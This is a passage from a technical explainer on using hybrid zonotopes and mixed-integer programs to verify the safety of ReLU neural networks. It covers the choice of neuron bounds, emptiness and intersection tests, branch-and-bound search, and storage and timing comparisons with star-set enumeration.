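The running example has one input and two neurons, with inputs x and −x, so its size is (9, 2, 6). Take a = 1 and write x = ξ₀. The first neuron uses the factors ξ₁ to ξ₄ and ξ^b₁, and the second uses ξ₅ to ξ₈ and ξ^b₂. The six equations are

$$\begin{aligned} \xi_1 - \xi_3 &= \xi^b_1 - 1, & \xi_2 - \xi_4 &= \xi^b_1 + 1, & \tfrac12(\xi_1 + \xi_2) &= \xi_0, \\ \xi_5 - \xi_7 &= \xi^b_2 - 1, & \xi_6 - \xi_8 &= \xi^b_2 + 1, & \tfrac12(\xi_5 + \xi_6) &= -\xi_0, \end{aligned}$$

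and the outputs are y₁ = ½(1 + ξ₁) and y₂ = ½(1 + ξ₅).

With ξ^b₁ = 1 and ξ^b₂ = −1, the first neuron is on and the second is off. The equations force ξ₂ = 1 and ξ₅ = −1, so x = ½(1 + ξ₁) ≥ 0, and the outputs (x, 0) form the horizontal segment. Swapping the signs of the two binary factors gives the vertical segment. If both factors are 1, the equations require x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and the output is the origin. If both are −1, they require x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, which also gives the origin.

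All four leaves are therefore non-empty, but two of them contain only the origin. When two neurons switch at exactly the same inputs, as they do here, the feasible combinations of the binary factors may not correspond one to one with activation patterns, although Ortiz and colleagues describe them as doing so. The representation is also larger than the hand-built one for the graph, of size (4, 1, 2), which uses the fact that the second neuron's input is the negative of the first's. The general construction doesn't use such relationships.

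A second layer shows what the links achieve. The earlier sections used one that computes min(h₁, h₂) as h₁ − max(h₁ − h₂, 0). It adds one neuron with factors ξ₉ to ξ₁₂, its two graph equations and the link

$$\tfrac12(\xi_9 + \xi_{10}) = \tfrac12(\xi_1 - \xi_5).$$

The size becomes (13, 3, 9), and the output is ½(ξ₁ − ξ₉). When x is positive, the new neuron is on and ξ₉ = ξ₁, so the output is 0. When x is negative, the first neuron and the new one are both off, so ξ₁ = ξ₉ = −1 and the output is 0. The hybrid zonotope stores the layer only once, unlike star enumeration, and gives no false outputs, unlike the triangle.

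### Other kinds of layer

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes a small patch of the image as input and neurons in the same group share weights. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) flattens the image into one long vector, so that a convolution becomes an ordinary layer with a large weight matrix whose entries are mostly zero. Average pooling, which replaces each patch by its mean, is an affine map, so it needs no binary factors.

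Max pooling keeps the largest value in each patch. This function is piecewise linear, so its graph is a union of polytopes and hence a hybrid zonotope. Max pooling can also be built from ReLU neurons, because max(p, q) = p + max(q − p, 0). A two-by-two patch takes three of these neurons.

Controllers with limits fit in as well. If an actuator can only deliver values between p and q, Zhang and colleagues write the limited control as

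$$\min(\max(u, p), q) = \max\big(q - p - \max(q - u, 0),\, 0\big) + p,$$

which adds two ReLU layers with one neuron per control signal in each.

Linear growth can still produce a very large hybrid zonotope. One classifier in Zhang and Xu's 2025 paper takes colour images with 3,072 input values and has 62,464 neurons. With one graph per neuron, its hybrid zonotope would have about 253,000 continuous generators and 62,464 binary ones. Zhang and Xu analyse the classifier by dropping most of the neurons and accepting an over-approximation.

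### The same constraints as an integer program

Before hybrid zonotopes existed, verifiers encoded each ReLU with one binary variable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the on/off constraints given earlier for MILPs, in which v lies between l and u and δ is 0 or 1. Optimization researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constants that switch a constraint off. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists many papers that use it for ReLU networks, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) still describes it as the most widely used formulation.

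The ReLU graph of Ortiz and colleagues turns out to be this encoding with l = −a and u = a. Set δ = (1 + ξ^b)/2. Since h = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁) and v − h = (a/2)(ξ₂ − 1), each constraint translates into a statement about the factors:

| Big-M constraint | In the hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | ξ₁ ≥ −1 |
| h ≥ v | ξ₂ ≤ 1 |
| h ≤ aδ | ξ₁ ≤ ξ^b, from ξ₁ − ξ₃ = ξ^b − 1 and ξ₃ ≤ 1 |
| h ≤ v + a(1 − δ) | ξ₂ ≥ ξ^b, from ξ₂ − ξ₄ = ξ^b + 1 and ξ₄ ≥ −1 |

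ξ₁ stands for the output, ξ₂ for the gap between input and output, and ξ₃ and ξ₄ are slack variables. Zhang and colleagues' version matches in the same way, with l = −α and u = β.

The hybrid zonotope therefore gives an existing encoding of the ReLU a new format. Ortiz and colleagues attribute its advantage to the shared factors, which preserve the connection between inputs and outputs when the network's set is used in further affine maps, intersections and control loops. A hand-written MILP can keep the same connection, but it needs new constraints for each question.

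Zhang and colleagues argue against using the big-M encoding to translate the network into a general model of switching systems before computing sets, because the translation adds auxiliary variables. Judging by the table, the general model would cause the extra size, since the big-M constraints themselves are no larger than the ReLU graph. A MILP solver gets nearly the same problem from either format, so large differences in speed should come from the bounds and from how well the program removes redundancy.

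### Choosing the bound

The construction is exact only if a is at least as large as the absolute value of every neuron's input, for every x in X. Ortiz and colleagues note that such an a always exists, because the network is continuous and the inputs are bounded, but they don't give a rule for finding it. In *zonoLAB*, the user passes a to the function that builds the set.

If a is too small, the set loses points without any error message, so it is an under-approximation and can't prove safety. In the running example with a = ½, the first link becomes ¼(ξ₁ + ξ₂) = ξ₀, so x can't leave the interval from −½ to ½, and the L shrinks to half its size. Suppose outputs with y₁ ≥ 0.9 are unsafe. The network produces them whenever x ≥ 0.9, but the computed set stops at y₁ = ½, so a verifier would report that the network is safe. A neuron with input x + 5 and a = 1 even makes the whole set empty, and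 then every safety property appears to hold.

Interval arithmetic gives a bound that is always large enough. If the outputs of the previous layer satisfy |h_j| ≤ r_j, then

$$|v_i| \le \sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j + |w_i|,$$

and the same number bounds |h_i| for the next layer. The largest of these numbers over the whole network is a safe choice of a. It is often much too large. For the min layer above, the rule gives 2, although the neuron's input never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The excess also compounds with depth. In a layer where each neuron adds up 50 inputs with weights of about 0.2, the bound grows tenfold, so three such layers multiply it by 1,000. A single a for the whole network has to cover the last layer, however small the numbers in the first.

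A user who has guessed a can also check the guess afterwards. If X is connected, the computed set isn't empty, and every neuron's input stays strictly between −a and a on that set, then no input is missing. At a missing input, some neuron's input would exceed a in absolute value. Because X is connected, the largest absolute neuron input would then equal a at some other point of X. The set would still contain that point, which contradicts the strict bound. The check takes up to two MILPs per neuron, so it is practical only for small networks. The bound also has to be recomputed after each retraining because the weights change.

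Making a very large avoids lost points and leaves the set itself unchanged. But it loosens the convex relaxation, which requires only that some ξ^b from −1 to 1 lies between ξ₁ and ξ₂, in other words that ξ₁ ≤ ξ₂. For one neuron this gives the triangle

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le \tfrac12(v + a),$$

with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0) and (a, a). If v really runs from −1 to 1 and a = 1, the relaxed output at v = 0 is at most ½. With a = 100 it can be 50. MILP solvers use relaxations to discard combinations of binary values, so a loose one makes them try more combinations.

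Rounding can also cause errors because solvers accept a binary variable that is slightly off its exact value. If the tolerance on δ is 10⁻⁵ and a is 10⁵, the constraint h ≤ aδ allows a neuron that should be off to output 1.

Tjeng and colleagues showed how much the bounds can matter by verifying a digit classifier with 4,804 neurons, first with separate lower and upper bounds and then with symmetric ones, replacing l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The average time to solve the final MILP for one image rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and the time to compute the bounds rose from 3.4 to 4,465 seconds. Their M still differed from neuron to neuron, so a single a for the whole network would be even looser. They used a MILP verifier rather than a hybrid zonotope, but the result applies to both because the constraints are the same.

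### A range for each neuron

The remedy is to give each neuron its own range [l, u]. The graph then takes one of three forms, which Zhang and Xu set out in their 2025 paper:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on. Its graph is one segment, with centre ((l + u)/2, (l + u)/2) and generator ((u − l)/2, (u − l)/2).
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off. Its graph is a horizontal segment, with centre ((l + u)/2, 0) and generator ((u − l)/2, 0).
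- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph is the bent line from before, with α = −l and β = u.

A stable neuron therefore needs only one continuous generator and its link equation, with no binary generator. If U of the N neurons are unstable, the network's size falls to (n + N + 3U, U, N + 2U). Stable neurons are affine, so they can also be substituted into the next layer's links, which removes their generators and equations and reduces the size to (n + 4U, U, 3U). The result is exact in every case, as long as the ranges contain the true ones.

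The reduction can be large. Tjeng and colleagues tested a digit classifier with two layers of 200 neurons each, where every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, they could prove all but about 55 of the 400 neurons stable from their bounds. For a network with those numbers, the three ways of building the set compare as follows.

| Construction | Size |
|---|---|
| One bound a for all neurons | (2,384, 400, 1,200) |
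| Own range for each neuron | (1,349, 55, 510) |
| Own ranges, stable neurons substituted | (1,004, 55, 165) |

In a much larger classifier trained for robustness, only about 312 of 48,064 neurons remained unstable. The number of unstable neurons depends on training. Two classifiers with 4,804 neurons each had 121 and 546 unstable ones, and the second took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the first.

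### Changing the input set

These ranges hold only for the input set that produced them, which conflicts with the reuse that Ortiz and colleagues emphasize. If F is the network's graph over a large box, the reachable set for any input set X inside the box is

$$Y = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I\end{bmatrix}\left(F \cap_{[I\;\,0]} X\right),$$

where the generalized intersection keeps the pairs (x, y) with x in X, and the matrix in front drops x. They use this idea on the network that tells 1s from 7s. The input set is a box around the average image of a digit, and they widen it step by step up to one standard deviation per pixel. Changes of about 0.3 standard deviations were enough to make the network misclassify some images.

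The intersection has a price. It needs one equation for each of the n input coordinates, to say that the x in F and the x in X are the same. It also keeps the n generators of the original box next to those of X. For an input set of size (n_g, n_b, n_c), the result has size

$$(n + n_g + 4N,\; n_b + N,\; n + n_c + 3N).$$

Corollary 1 of Ortiz and colleagues includes the n extra equations but again omits the n generators. For the running example, building F over the interval from −2 to 2 and then restricting it to the interval from −1 to 1 gives (10, 2, 7) instead of (9, 2, 6). For the network with 40 neurons and two inputs, the size grows from (162, 40, 120) to (164, 40, 122), a negligible increase. For the digit network, it would grow from (824, 10, 30) to (1,608, 10, 814), so restating the input would take more space than the whole network.

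A program can avoid this by including X in the product from the start and replacing it when the input set changes. The input appears only in the rows for x and in the first layer's links, so a new X changes only its own generators and equations and the constants in those rows and links. The bounds must still cover the new set.

Wide bounds are therefore better for reuse, because they hold for every input set that might come up, but narrow bounds make solving faster. Tjeng and colleagues measured both effects. When they computed bounds once for all possible images instead of separately around each image, the preparation time per image fell from 3.4 to 1.5 seconds, not counting 3,593 seconds spent once at the start. But the average time to solve the MILP rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. For image classifiers with small perturbations, fresh bounds for each input set are clearly worthwhile. Wide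 bounds slow solving much less for a controller with a few inputs and a few dozen neurons, and reuse takes little computation there because n is small.

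## How is a safety property checked on a hybrid zonotope?

Given bounds on the neurons, building the network's hybrid zonotope takes only matrix arithmetic. According to *zonoLAB*, a generalized intersection takes work proportional to m·n·n_g, where the set has n dimensions and n_g generators and the matrix R has m rows. A Cartesian product takes a constant number of steps.

After this arithmetic, a program still has to search over the binary factors, usually by solving a MILP, to find out whether the set contains an unsafe output, or any point at all. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes the hybrid zonotope as an encoding that transfers the complexity to a MILP solver. *pyspect* (2025), a toolbox that analyses control systems through their reachable sets, also works directly on the matrices, but according to its description, practical use often still requires MILPs and partial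 enumeration.

### Testing for emptiness

A hybrid zonotope is empty when no allowed factors satisfy its equations. Zhang and Xu test this by extending the LP for constrained zonotopes to binary factors:

$$Z \ne \emptyset \iff \min\{\max_j |\xi^c_j| : A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b,\; \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b}\} \le 1.$$

The MILP drops the limits on the continuous factors and minimizes the largest absolute value among them. The set is empty if this minimum exceeds 1, or if the equations have no solution whatever values the binary factors take.

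Rounding errors matter here because the minimum can never fall below 1 for a ReLU network. In the ReLU graph of Ortiz and colleagues, ξ^b = 1 requires ξ₂ − ξ₄ = 2 and ξ^b = −1 requires ξ₁ − ξ₃ = −2, so some factor always has an absolute value of at least 1. Every non-empty set that keeps these equations therefore has a minimum of exactly 1. A tiny numerical error could make such a set look empty, which in a safety check would be a false proof of safety. To avoid this, a program can treat a set as empty only if the minimum exceeds 1 by more than the solver's tolerance.

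In a doctoral thesis on hybrid zonotopes, Bird (2022) keeps the limits on the continuous factors as constraints and looks for any solution, so the solver can stop at the first one it finds. Bird notes that solvers can often decide whether a solution exists much faster than they can find the best one, although both problems are hard in the worst case. Adding the equations G^cξ^c + G^bξ^b = z − c turns the same MILP into a test of whether the point z is in the set.

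### Intersecting with the unsafe region

Let Y be the reachable set and O the unsafe region, also stored as a hybrid zonotope. The network is safe exactly when Y and O do not intersect, so the program forms their generalized intersection, with the identity matrix as R, and tests whether it is empty. Zhang and Xu state this as a necessary and sufficient condition for safety, so the check is sound and complete if the solver is exact. The unsafe region need not be convex; in one of their examples it is a star-shaped region in the plane, and one MILP per time step still checks it. An unsafe half-space, such as all outputs with y₁ ≥ 0.9, is unbounded and so isn't a hybrid zonotope, but the half-space formula imposes it with one slack factor and one equation.

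In the running example, suppose the unsafe region is the box [0.3, 0.45] × [0.3, 0.45]. The L doesn't touch the box, since every point on the L has a coordinate equal to 0. But the box lies inside the triangle, because the coordinates of any point in it add up to at most 0.9.

Take the hand-built version of the L, which has one binary factor. The box has centre (0.375, 0.375) and generators (0.075, 0) and (0, 0.075), so the intersection adds the equations

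$$\tfrac12\xi_1 - 0.075\,\gamma_1 = -0.125, \qquad \tfrac12\xi_2 - 0.075\,\gamma_2 = -0.125,$$

which restrict both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to values from −0.4 to −0.1. If ξ^b = 1, the L's own equations require ξ₂ = −1. If ξ^b = −1, they require ξ₁ = −1. Neither is possible, so the network is safe. In the minimization form of the test, both choices give a minimum of about 1.52, well above the threshold.

### How a solver searches

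With 40 binary factors, a solver can't try every combination as we just did. MILP solvers use branch-and-bound, which starts from the set's convex relaxation. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* writes this as the constrained zonotope ⟨[G^c G^b], c, [A^c A^b], b⟩. If this larger set doesn't intersect the unsafe region, a single LP proves safety. If the LP has a solution in which every binary factor is −1 or 1, that solution is a violation. Otherwise the solver picks a binary factor with a value in between and creates two subproblems, with that factor set to −1 in one and 1 in the other. It repeats the process on each subproblem and drops any whose LP has no solution.

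For the hand-built L and the unsafe box, the first LP has a solution (the minimum is about 0.65), so it doesn't establish whether the property holds. Neither of the two subproblems has a solution, so the solver has proved safety with three LPs.

The general construction has one binary factor per neuron, which makes the search slightly longer. Recall that with a = 1, the relaxation limits the output of an undecided neuron to at most ½(v + 1), where v is its input. A solver that branches on the first neuron then works through these LPs:

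| First neuron | Second neuron | Result of the LP |
|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | has a solution, such as x = 0 with output (0.3, 0.3) |
| off | undecided | no solution, because y₁ = 0 |
| on | undecided | has a solution, such as x = 0.3 with output (0.3, 0.3) |
| on | on | no solution, because x = y₁ ≥ 0.3 and −x = y₂ ≥ 0.3 contradict each other |
| on | off | no solution, because y₂ = 0 |

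The third row shows how loose the relaxation can be. When x is at least 0.3, the second neuron's input is at most −0.3, so the neuron is off. The relaxation still allows it an output of up to ½(−0.3 + 1) = 0.35, because it uses the range from −1 to 1 set before branching. A solver that recomputes the ranges after each branch would detect that the second neuron is off and skip the last two LPs.

On a network this small, branch-and-bound solves five LPs, one more than checking each of the four activation patterns separately. It helps when a subproblem fails early. The LP in the second row ruled out two patterns at once, and in a network with N binary factors, an LP that fails after k of them are fixed rules out 2^(N−k) combinations. In the worst case, hardly any subproblem fails before the last level, and the number of LPs grows exponentially with N.

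### Bounds on the outputs

An emptiness test gives a yes-or-no answer. An engineer may also want to know by how much a system could exceed a limit, which requires the largest value of a linear expression lᵀz over the set:

$$\max\{l^T(c + G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b) : A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b,\; -1 \le \xi^c_j \le 1,\; \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b}\}.$$

This takes one MILP. Finding the smallest and largest value of each coordinate takes two MILPs per coordinate and gives the tightest box around the set. In the running example, the largest y₁ is 1. Solving the first LP already gives this value, because both binary factors are −1 or 1 in its solution (x = 1, first neuron on, second neuron off).

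When the property is a limit on one expression, the solver can stop early. During the search it always has an upper bound on the maximum, taken from the subproblems still open. To prove that an output stays below 0.9, it can stop as soon as this bound drops below 0.9, without finding the maximum.

Bird also uses many directions l at once. The maximum in each direction gives a half-space that contains the set, and the intersection of these half-spaces approaches the convex hull as the number of directions grows. This convex enclosure is convenient, but it can't replace the intersection test. In the running example, the unsafe box lies inside the convex hull, so adding more directions would never prove safety.

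### Containment in a safe region

Some specifications give a safe region that the outputs must not leave. If the region is a polytope with known inequalities, it is enough to maximize the left-hand side of each inequality over the reachable set and compare the maximum with the limit. Each inequality takes one MILP, so a box in n dimensions takes 2n.

A region given only by generators, or one that isn't convex, has no such list of inequalities. For these regions, Bird uses the complement test described earlier. The program computes the complement within a bounded region, which must contain the reachable set. The tightest box around the reachable set would work, but finding it takes 2n MILPs. A looser box, computed from the absolute values of the generators, requires no optimization.

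Bird's complement includes the boundary of the safe region, so a set that touches the boundary from inside fails the test. For example, the L consists of two of the triangle's sides, so it fails the complement test, even though checking the triangle's three inequalities would show that it is contained. The safe region must also be full-dimensional, so it cannot be a flat set such as the L.

### Recovering the offending input

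If the MILP has a solution, the solver returns values for all the factors, including those of the input set. Substituting these values into x = c_x + G_xξ gives an input that violates the property. This works even if the set being tested contains only outputs, because the affine map that drops x removes rows from the generator matrices but keeps all the factors and equations.

Suppose the unsafe region in the running example is [0.7, 0.8] × [0, 0.1] instead. The solver might return ξ₀ = 0.75, ξ^b₁ = 1 and ξ^b₂ = −1. Since x = ξ₀, the unsafe input is 0.75, and the binary factors mean that the first neuron is on and the second is off. Running the network on 0.75 gives (0.75, 0), which is in the unsafe region.

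That final run is always worth doing because it takes almost no computation and catches errors from rounding or a badly chosen bound. It also shows when a solution of the relaxation is not a real violation. For example, the first LP for the box [0.3, 0.45] × [0.3, 0.45] could return x = 0 with the output (0.3, 0.3), but the network's true output at 0 is the origin. A verdict of "safe" is harder to confirm because the evidence is a tree of infeasible LPs.

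One violation may not be enough for someone who wants to repair a network. The set of all inputs that lead to the unsafe region O is

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & 0\end{bmatrix}\left(F \cap_{[0\;\,I]} O\right),$$

where F is the network's graph. The intersection keeps the pairs (x, y) with y in O, and the matrix in front keeps only x. For the box [0.7, 0.8] × [0, 0.1], this is a hybrid zonotope of size (11, 2, 8) that describes the interval from 0.7 to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues use the graph in a similar way to find the states from which a control loop enters a given set. The matrices for the offending inputs are easy to write down even when there are none, so a program still needs a MILP to find out whether the set is empty.

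### Handwritten digits

Ortiz and colleagues used output bounds to examine the small classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. They trained it on 13,007 images to output +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 7, and it classified 99.5 percent of 2,163 test images correctly. Yet the outputs for real 1s and for real 7s each covered nearly the whole range from −1 to 1.

Each input set is a box around a digit's average image, in which each pixel may differ from the average by up to α times its standard deviation. Two MILPs with ten binary factors each give the exact smallest and largest output over the box. When α is close to 0, the box is nearly a single image and the output is close to the correct value. As α grows, each box contains the smaller ones, so the range of outputs cannot narrow, and misclassifications appear at about α = 0.3.

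Accuracy on test images had given little sign of this, and testing more images might not have revealed it either, since the box contains every combination of pixel changes. Ortiz and colleagues add that at α = 0.3, random samples from the box around the average 7 still look like 7s to a person. But the worst-case image that the solver finds may look different, and judging whether the network's mistake is unreasonable depends on that image. The box also lets pixels vary independently, unlike in real handwriting, so it includes speckled images that nobody would draw.

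Widening the box step by step finds the threshold only approximately. A single MILP could find it exactly by minimizing α subject to the network's equations and the constraint that the output is on the wrong side of 0. This is possible because the condition that each pixel stays within α standard deviations is linear in α.

With ten neurons there are at most 1,024 activation patterns, few enough to check one by one. The study therefore shows what kinds of questions the format can be used to answer, but not how well the search performs on large networks.

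### Listing the non-empty leaves

The checks above don't require listing the polytopes in the set, but drawing the set does. *zonoLAB* plots a hybrid zonotope by finding every combination of binary factors that gives a non-empty leaf, then drawing each leaf separately.

A solver can produce the list one leaf at a time. After finding a solution with binary factors s₁, …, s_{n_b}, the program adds the inequality

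$$\sum_k s_k\,\xi^b_k \le n_b - 2$$

and solves again. The sum equals n_b only for the combination already found, and changing any factor lowers it by at least 2, so the inequality excludes exactly that combination. The list is complete when no solution remains.

Usually only a tiny fraction of the combinations give non-empty leaves. Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to approximate cos x₁ + sin x₂, and it has 829 non-empty leaves out of 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations. Their controller with 12 neurons has 32 out of 4,096.

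Drawing the leaves adds a lot of computation, because the program finds the corners of each polytope with LPs. One random constrained zonotope in three dimensions, with 50 generators and 26 equations, had 7,668 corners, and *zonoLAB* solved 15,432 LPs to plot it, which took about a minute. In a nonlinear control example, listing and plotting the leaves took 1.1 seconds for a set with 44 binary factors and 38 leaves. Eleven time steps later, the set had 528 binary factors and 4,732 leaves, and the same work took 482 seconds. The time per leaf rose from about 0.03 to 0.1 seconds, probably because every leaf keeps all the generators and equations of the set.

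Bird reduces the work by updating the list of non-empty leaves with each set operation, so the program never has to start from all 2^(n_b) combinations. An intersection can empty a leaf but can't make an empty one non-empty, so the program only needs to check pairs of non-empty leaves from the two sets. In a Minkowski sum or a Cartesian product, every such pair gives a non-empty leaf, so the program can list the new leaves without solving anything.

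## Is one hybrid zonotope cheaper than many separate stars?

A list of stars and a hybrid zonotope can describe exactly the same reachable set, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much memory and computation each needs. One hybrid zonotope usually takes less memory to store and less computation to build. But answering a question about it requires solving a MILP, and the solver then has to do the search over activation patterns that star enumeration does while building the list.

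| Cost | List of stars | Hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | grows with the number of pieces | grows with the size of the network |
| Building | up to two LPs per neuron and piece | matrix arithmetic, once each neuron has a range |
| Answering one question | one small LP per piece | one MILP with a binary factor per unstable neuron |

Papers on hybrid zonotopes don't always distinguish the memory needed to store a set from the work needed to search it. Ortiz and colleagues write that the number of binary variables grows exponentially with star sets but linearly with their method. But stars have no binary variables. The number of stars can grow exponentially, which increases storage, so the fair comparison is with the storage a hybrid zonotope needs, not with the number of binary factors a solver still has to search over.

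### Storing the set

The 40-neuron network that approximates cos x₁ + sin x₂ has a hybrid zonotope of size (162, 40, 120), with 829 non-empty leaves out of 2^40. Most entries in its matrices are zero. Each neuron contributes six non-zero entries through its graph and two through its link, plus one for each incoming weight. Including the right-hand sides and the output weights, about 800 numbers describe the hybrid zonotope.

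A list needs one star for each of the 829 pieces. The star for a four-sided piece takes about 15 numbers, three for each inequality and three for the affine formula that gives the output. At that size, the list holds about 12,000 numbers, even after the program deletes every redundant inequality. For the 12-neuron controller, which has 32 non-empty leaves out of 2^12, the same count gives about 190 numbers for the hybrid zonotope and 480 for the list.

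Separate stars can also take less storage than one hybrid zonotope. Ortiz and colleagues follow that controller for five time steps from a small box of starting states. The hybrid zonotope for the last step has 60 binary factors, 12 for each step, and about 250 continuous generators. Only eight of the 2^60 combinations of binary values are possible. Eight stars with two coefficients each would describe the same set in about 150 numbers, compared with roughly 1,000 for the hybrid zonotope.

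The hybrid zonotope saves space when the pieces greatly outnumber the neurons, and the number of pieces depends on both the input set and the network. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, and its hybrid zonotope would hold roughly 16,000 numbers. A star that kept an inequality for every neuron would hold about 1,800, so nine such stars would take up about the same space. A tiny input set may produce fewer than nine pieces, but a wide one produces far more.

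These counts assume that the program stores only non-zero entries. A program that stores the full matrices needs about 15N² entries for N neurons, so its memory use grows quadratically even though the number of generators grows linearly.

### Building it

Building the hybrid zonotope requires computing a range for every neuron and then filling in the matrices. Most of the computation goes into the ranges. The 2022 construction by Zhang and Xu finds them with MILPs, so it already does part of the search during construction. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* instead uses CROWN, which passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network without solving integer programs.

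Star enumeration does more work at this stage, solving up to two LPs per neuron on every piece, or at most 66,320 for 40 neurons and 829 pieces. If the program removes empty pieces as it goes, the finished list contains none. A finished hybrid zonotope contains all 2^40 leaves, and building it doesn't identify which are empty. The two building times are therefore not directly comparable, because only the star time includes the search for nonempty pieces.

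### Answering a question

To check whether the set intersects an unsafe polytope, a program that stores a list of stars solves one LP per star. Each LP is small, with two variables in the example above. A program that stores one hybrid zonotope instead solves a single MILP, whose relaxation has 202 variables and 120 equations.

The worst case for the MILP is exponential in the number of binary factors, but a solver needs nothing like 2^40 LPs when few activation patterns occur. Suppose it fixes the neurons in network order, first layer first:

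1. After it has fixed the first k neurons, their outputs are exact affine functions of the input.
2. The relaxations of the remaining neurons always leave room for their true values. The LP therefore has a solution exactly when some input has this partial pattern.
3. Each partial pattern that occurs is the beginning of at least one full pattern that occurs. With P full patterns, at most P subproblems survive at each level of the search.
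4. Each surviving subproblem has two children, so for N neurons the solver needs at most 1 + 2NP LPs.

For the 40-neuron network this gives 66,321, almost exactly the limit for star enumeration, because both methods cut the same input set at the same neurons. The unsafe region adds constraints to the solver's LPs, which can only remove more subproblems.

Solvers choose their own branching order and often start with a neuron that looks decisive for the query. This may end the search early, but it can also lengthen it, because an LP with a late neuron fixed and earlier ones relaxed may have a solution even when no input produces the fixed state. The argument shows that some order is no worse than enumeration, but it doesn't guarantee that a solver will choose such an order.

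Three circumstances help the solver:

- The network has few inputs or a small input set, so few patterns occur.
- The convex relaxation is tight, so subproblems fail early. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* notes that convergence improves when the relaxation equals the convex hull.
- The network is unsafe, and the solver comes across a violation before it has searched everything.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two test sets from the competition that remove these advantages. SAT ReLU translates random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, using up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. The number of candidate assignments doubles with each variable. ReluSplitter rewrites an existing network so that stable neurons become unstable. The new network computes the same function, but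 its properties are harder to verify. The difficulty thus depends on how many neurons can switch as well as on the shape of the reachable set.

The better choice also depends on the number of questions. Once the stars have been listed, each further question takes another small LP per star, whereas a MILP solver normally starts its search again. For a single yes-or-no question, the hybrid zonotope avoids building an unnecessary list. For hundreds of questions about one set, it may be better to enumerate the leaves once and keep them.

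### Timing comparisons

Zhang and Xu compared their hybrid zonotope method with their earlier method, which keeps a list of constrained zonotopes. One test was a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the controller sets the acceleration. Both methods computed the exact reachable sets for two time steps. The other test was one step of a vehicle model with four state variables.

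Chung and Kousik measured how long it took to retrain a network until its outputs avoided an unsafe region. Their baseline was also their own earlier method, which constructs a constrained zonotope for every conceivable activation pattern of a layer.

| Test | One hybrid zonotope | Separate constrained zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu, double integrator | 0.146 s | 0.312 s |
| Zhang and Xu, vehicle model | 0.062 s | 0.110 s |
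| Chung and Kousik, 10 neurons | 0.081 s | 3.727 s |
| Chung and Kousik, 20 neurons | 0.111 s | 1,597.947 s |
| Chung and Kousik, 30 neurons | 0.107 s | timed out |

Zhang and Xu's method took about half as long in both tests, even though it uses the 2022 construction, whose size can grow exponentially. The tests were too small for that growth to matter. Checking safety on the double integrator took 0.016 seconds with the MILPs and 0.063 seconds with the LPs. Zhang and Xu attribute this difference to their method needing only one MILP per time step. But they solved the MILPs with Gurobi and the LPs with MOSEK, so the choice of solver may explain part of the gap.

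They also ran approximate methods by other groups on the double integrator, and exact computation proved practical at this scale. A method that uses only LPs took 0.032 seconds, but its set was larger than the exact one by 3.34 times the exact set's size. Splitting the starting set into parts reduced this excess to 0.23 times the exact size but raised the time to 2.297 seconds. The approximate methods based on semidefinite programming, a more general and slower kind of convex optimization, took between 109 and 5,223 seconds.

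The gap in Chung and Kousik's test is much wider, a factor of about 14,000 at 20 neurons. The gap per training step is even larger, 0.011 seconds against 320 seconds, because the older method happened to need fewer steps. Going from 10 to 20 neurons made the older method's steps 857 times slower, close to the 1,024-fold increase in the number of activation patterns.

But that baseline is an unusually wasteful way to list the pieces, since at 20 neurons it builds more than a million sets to find at most 211 regions. Star enumeration that splits sets one neuron at a time would probably perform much closer to the hybrid zonotope. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against enumerating every activation pattern, but it gives little evidence of how the hybrid zonotope compares with a good star tool. Chung and Kousik also ran each experiment only once, because the older method was so slow.

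Their most informative numbers for verification are the times of the MILP checks, which they recorded separately:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Time for one MILP check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.004 s |
| 60 | 60 | 0.026 s |
| 120 | 120 | 0.101 s |
| 240 | 240 | 0.317 s |
| 120, 120 | 240 | 0.423 s |
| 80, 80, 80 | 240 | 1.396 s |

Each of the last three rows is a single check that proved the network safe, so the solver couldn't stop early at a violation. The speed surprised Chung and Kousik because the worst case is 2^240 combinations, and they suggest that Gurobi's internal optimizations may explain it. They gave every neuron the range from −50 to 50, which is wide for inputs between −1 and 1.

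The number of inputs probably explains much of it. With two inputs, one layer of 240 neurons has at most 28,921 regions, a tiny fraction of 2^240. The check took more than four times as long with the same 240 neurons in three layers as with one layer. The test doesn't show what would happen with ten or 100 inputs.

Neither pair of researchers ran an optimized star tool such as NNV or nnenum, which Bak and colleagues developed from their faster version of star enumeration. No published test appears to compare hybrid zonotopes with either tool on the same networks and computer. Ortiz and colleagues give no running times. The evidence for a speed advantage therefore comes from small networks and from baselines that the researchers had written themselves earlier.

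### What separate stars do well

Stars are independent, so processors can work on them in parallel without exchanging results. Branch-and-bound solvers also use several processors, but the processors have to share a search tree, and the speed-up is less predictable.

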